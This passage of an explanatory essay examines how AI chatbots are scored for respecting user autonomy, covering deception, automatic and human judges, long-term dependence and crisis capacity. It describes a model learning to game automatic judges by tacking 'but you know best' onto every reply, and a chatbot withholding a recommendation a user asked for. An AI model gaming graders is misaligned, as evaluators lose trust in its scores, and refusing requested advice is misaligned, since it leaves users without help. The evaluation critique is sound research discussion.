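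These results do not show that people are indifferent to making their own decisions. Privacy ranked near the top, and people may value it largely because it lets them control who knows what about them. "Freedom and autonomy" is also an abstract phrase, and someone who ranks it low might still be angry if a chatbot tricked them into changing doctors.

Developers should also forbid deception whatever users prefer, but let users choose how much help they want with thinking for themselves. The 47 percent cannot give up other people's right not to be deceived, just as most patients' support for a preference predictor does not permit doctors to use it on the rest. But if a user wants a quick answer and no lesson, a model that teaches them anyway overrides a harmless choice for their own good. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a useful guess to a clarifying question.

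### What the scores measure

A model can talk about autonomy without respecting it. For example, a patient might ask two chatbots about knee surgery. One replies that the decision is entirely the patient's and that it will support any choice, but does not mention that physical therapy might work just as well. The other explains both options and their risks but does not say whose decision it is. The second has done more for the patient's autonomy, but a judge looking for explicit statements might prefer the first.

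Sharma and colleagues found that their automatic judges sometimes gave different verdicts on two replies with identical advice because one had added something like "but you know best". Training a model to score well with such a judge could lead it to attach this phrase to everything. Users would soon stop noticing it, as they have with cookie notices.

The judges may also share the faults of the models they grade. Yang and colleagues kept each model from grading its own answers and compared the results with scores that three people gave to 100 answers. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the people's average, compared with 0.59 for a single judge. These checks reduce the concern about random errors and favouritism by any one model. However, the nine judges came from the ten models being tested, and all were probably trained on similar text. Averaging their scores would not remove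 a mistake they all made, such as treating polite phrases as respect.

Human judges disagree about what supports agency, so they are not a simple solution. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 replies. o3's agreement with the people's average was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. Sharma and colleagues report that their judge was within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" and "moderate" are one level apart and, of the two, only "moderate" counts towards the figures for each subject.

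All three teams also judged replies or conversations in isolation, although dependence can build up over months. Someone who asks a chatbot to write every difficult message to their sister for a year may no longer know how to talk to her, even though each reply could get full marks. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations. They also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. Velez and colleagues followed their volunteers for weeks to study persuasion, and researchers could study dependence in a similar way.

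None of these scores properly accounts for whether a user is able to decide. Prégent and Grinbaum have trainees discuss a chatbot whose user asks for privacy and then says they are panicking. The trainees must decide whether the chatbot should alert a parent, teacher or doctor, and whether it should tell the user. A doctor would first try to find out how serious the danger was and whether the person still had the capacity to decide. Sharma and colleagues also think that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis, but it would be paternalistic for a model to apply a crisis rule to everyone who had had a bad day.

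A chatbot can also fail people by refusing to advise them. Suppose a woman has spent a week comparing two job offers and asks a chatbot which it would take. If it replies that only she can decide, it has told her something she already knew and withheld the opinion she asked for. She would still make the decision herself if it gave an honest recommendation, explained its reasons and said what it did not know.

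Evaluators could test for this by writing their questions in pairs, with the woman asking for a recommendation in one version and only for the facts in the other. A model that always defers or always recommends would fail one question in each pair.
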